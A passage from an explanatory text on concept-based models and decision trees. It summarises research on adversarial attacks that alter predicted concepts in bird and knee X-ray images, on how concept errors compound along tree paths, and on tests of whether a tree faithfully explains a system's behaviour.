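An attacker can also deliberately change the concepts a model predicts from an image without changing the class it predicts. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for image changes that do this and are too small for a person to notice. In one example, the model reports severe bone spurs in a knee X-ray while its overall grade for the disease stays the same. A doctor who trusted the concepts might treat a problem that the patient doesn't have.

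The researchers attacked up to 500 test images from each data set, skipping those for which the model gave a wrong answer or got many concepts wrong. Their attempts to erase concepts from bird photographs succeeded for 66 per cent of the targets in jointly trained models and 56 per cent in sequentially trained ones. For the X-rays, where they counted only large changes in a concept's value, the figures were 62 and 54 per cent. An ordinary attack that ignored the concepts erased at most 1 per cent on these two data sets.

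In another attack, they removed some concepts and added others at the same time. They measured the overlap between the old and new lists as the number of concepts in both divided by the number in at least one. For the birds, the overlap fell to about 0.2, the same as for two lists of 30 concepts with 10 in common (10/50).

Training on altered images made the models more resistant. The best version reduced successful erasures to 23 per cent for birds and 1 per cent for X-rays. Ordinary photographs don't contain such tailored changes, so the attacks show that a model can misread concepts, but not how often it does so in normal use.

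None of these models ended in a tree. A hard tree would limit the attack, because flipping a concept on the path sends the case down the other branch, where the answer stays the same only if the case reaches another leaf with the same class. In a tree with one leaf for each species, the answer would always change. But a medical tree might have only two answers, "refer" and "don't refer", spread over many leaves, so an attacker could change the reason for a decision without changing the decision.

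*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) proposes the opposite attack, which involves finding images that keep the same predicted concepts but get a different answer. A tree that receives only yes-or-no concepts is immune to this attack, because the same inputs always lead to the same leaf. If the attack succeeds, some other information must be reaching the output.

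Concept models have an advantage over prototype networks here. *Birds look like cars* (2025) reports that an attacker can't secretly replace a concept model's concepts the way one can replace a network's prototypes, because training ties each concept to human labels. It adds that more sophisticated attacks on concept models may still be possible.

### How errors add up along a path

Even without an attacker, misread values can spoil a path, as in the bird and triage trees. If each value is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all the values on a path with d splits are right with probability

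p^d.

The bottleneck model in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues predicted 94.8 per cent of concepts correctly. On a path with four splits, the chance of getting all four concepts right is 0.948⁴, or about 81 per cent, so nearly one bird in five would follow a path with at least one wrong reading. To get all four right 95 per cent of the time, the front end would need to read each concept correctly about 98.7 per cent of the time.

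The errors are unlikely to be independent. If the network infers the wing, body and tail values from the head, one misread head can produce several wrong values together, which makes the share of wholly correct paths higher than the calculation suggests. With four values that are each right 94.8 per cent of the time, that share could be as high as 94.8 per cent if all the errors fall on the same birds, or as low as 100 − 4 × 5.2 = 79.2 per cent if no two errors fall on the same bird. The calculated 81 per cent is therefore close to the worst case.

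But shared errors are harder for a reader to notice. A path with one wrong value may contain an odd combination, such as a duck's bill on a sparrow's body. If the network mistakes one species for another and gets all four values wrong together, the path gives a consistent description of the wrong bird.

The 94.8 per cent is an uncertain measure of what the network can detect, because it comes from the usual species labels. When Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of model on labels for individual photographs, it got 80.2 per cent right. At that rate, four readings would all be right only about 41 per cent of the time. Some of the errors are the annotators', so the true figure is probably higher.

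Average accuracy over all concepts can also hide failures on the ones a tree needs. If a concept occurs in 4 per cent of photographs, a predictor that always answers "no" is 96 per cent accurate. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Its images fall into 36 classes, and each shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture. One model learned its concepts from the output of an automatic object detector and predicted them with 85 per cent accuracy. If it had identified each of an object's three attributes correctly 85 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it would have got all three right for 61 per cent of objects.

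When Schmalwasser and colleagues applied a rule that takes the concept values literally, it chose the right class only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for guessing. They found that the detector had trouble recognising concepts that were present. A final step trained on the same values got about 100 per cent right, because it had learned how to use them regardless of what they meant.

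### Testing a particular system

People may perform better with a tree even if it doesn't explain the system, so better performance doesn't show that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight words and would make better decisions, although those words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A designer can instead run four kinds of test on the system itself.

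One way to test whether the tree explains the system's behaviour is to intervene on an input. An engineer sets a concept to "yes" by hand, works out from the tree what the system should output, and compares this with the actual output. A mismatch shows that something bypasses or overrides the tree. Matches over many cases are good evidence that nothing does but, like perfect fidelity, they don't show what the concept means.

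To test whether a concept's score depends on the part it names, the engineer has to change the picture. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, blurring the named part lowered the concept embedding model's scores by only 0.034 on average, and blurring a random area lowered them by about half as much. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, and a person watching only that concept's score would have seen almost no change. In the model limited to small patches, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437, on a scale from −1 to 1, and blurring random areas lowered it by far less.

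A blurred bird is an unusual picture, and a predictor may reasonably infer what a hidden tail looks like from the rest of the bird. Replacing a brown tail with a white one would be more informative, because the picture would then contain direct evidence that the tail is not brown. Such edits are harder to make, and a good result for tails would not be evidence of a good result for wings.

Another test is to replace a part of the system and measure the difference, as Singh and colleagues did when they substituted trees for neurons in OthelloGPT. If an engineer replaces the tree with a fixed answer and the system's outputs hardly change, the tree wasn't responsible for them. Saralajew and colleagues ran a version of this test when they trained new final steps on the displayed scores. A difference could also mean that the replacement is too weak, so they checked that the same kind of final step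 matched the original model when given the full lists of numbers. The measured difference is usually an average over many cases, so it doesn't show whether the tree determined one patient's result.

The third test substitutes meaningless inputs, such as the random words that Wang and Paschke used. If accuracy stays the same, then accuracy can't be evidence that the input names mean anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that this can happen with far fewer than 512 inputs, the number needed to recover 512 arbitrary numbers. If the numbers that describe the images vary in only 40 independent directions, 40 random weighted sums of them are enough for a final step to reproduce the original network's answers. Their proof assumes that the final step can do the necessary algebra, which a small hard tree generally can't. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the tree may just lack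 the capacity to decode meaningless inputs.

The last test is to repeat the measurements on changed data. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained concepts such as "striped" on abstract patterns and then used them on images of single objects. The concepts were 98 per cent accurate on the patterns but 77 per cent accurate on the objects. A final step trained on the object images still got 100 per cent of the classes right, while the rule that treated the predicted concepts as correct got 21 per cent. A designer who measured only the system's accuracy would not have noticed that the concepts had become less accurate.

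They also propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the new data. A simple classifier tries to tell whether an image comes from the old data or the new. If its error rate is ε, the difference between the two sets is roughly

2 × (1 − 2ε).

An error rate of 50 per cent (guessing) gives 0, and one of 5 per cent gives 1.8. Across pairs of the four artificial data sets, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the concepts' errors after the move. A small difference is reassuring only about the data compared, and it doesn't rule out a concept that was already wrong on the original data.

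### What a readable last step can still do

A tree can be useful even if its front end fails some of these tests. When the system makes a mistake, a person can compare the values on the path with the facts of the case. If any value is wrong, the error began in the front end, as in Zhou and Chen's thyroid cases. Otherwise, the tree is at fault.

People can also correct a wrong value, but this can backfire if the tree learned from values with a different meaning, as with the woodpeckers. Saralajew and colleagues expect the same problem when a score for "curved beak" tracks the species instead, but they didn't test corrections directly.

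Growing the tree on true concept values avoids part of this problem. Margeloiu and colleagues found support for such independent training when they had models grade arthritis in X-rays using only one of ten concepts. Depending on the concept, the typical error in the grade was 0.59 to 0.80 with the concept's true value, 0.58 to 0.79 with independently trained models, and only 0.44 to 0.50 with jointly trained ones. The single value in the jointly trained models therefore contained information beyond the concept. The labels still have to describe the individual case. A tree that has learned only from lists of typical features may send a bird down the wrong branch if the bird is accurately described as lacking one of them.

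Researchers can also prove properties of a readable component, for example that the repaired Pong tree never loses. The proof holds for any values the tree receives, within its model of the game, so an engineer who later finds a fault can rule out the tree and examine the front end.

Using context is sometimes acceptable. A birdwatcher who recognises a species from its head can infer the colour of its hidden tail. If the system will only be used on birds like those in its training data, a value that means "this species usually has a brown tail" may be good enough. But that value won't help someone who wants to find birds with unusual tails or needs to know whether the photograph shows the tail.

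Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input space. A designer of a concept tree could also grade each split. In the audit's small-patch model with labels for individual photographs, a split on a head feature would have more support than one on a tail or leg feature. A path that tests only well-supported concepts then deserves more confidence than a path in the same tree that depends on leg features.

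### Trees that use measurements directly

The strongest guarantees are possible when f(x) = x, so that the tree receives measured quantities and its output is the system's decision. There are then no network outputs to interpret, and no other component can bypass or override the tree. This is why Bastani and colleagues could verify their controllers for a given model of the physics, but couldn't extend the proof to a step that finds the ball in an image.

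Measurements can be wrong too, but engineers often know how large the error can be. Suppose a controller's tree tests whether a pole's angle is above 0.5, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1. If the sensor shows 0.7, the true angle is at least 0.6 and the tree takes the correct branch. Only readings between 0.4 and 0.6 could lead to the wrong branch, and verification software can check that both branches are safe for those readings.

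A concept predictor has no such limit. The attacks by Sinha and colleagues changed concepts from present to absent with alterations that a person can't see, so a value far from the threshold doesn't guarantee that the tree takes the correct branch. An engineer can compare a sensor with a reference instrument over its whole range, but can compare a value labelled "curved beak" only with people's labels for a sample of photographs. The next photograph may differ from all of them.
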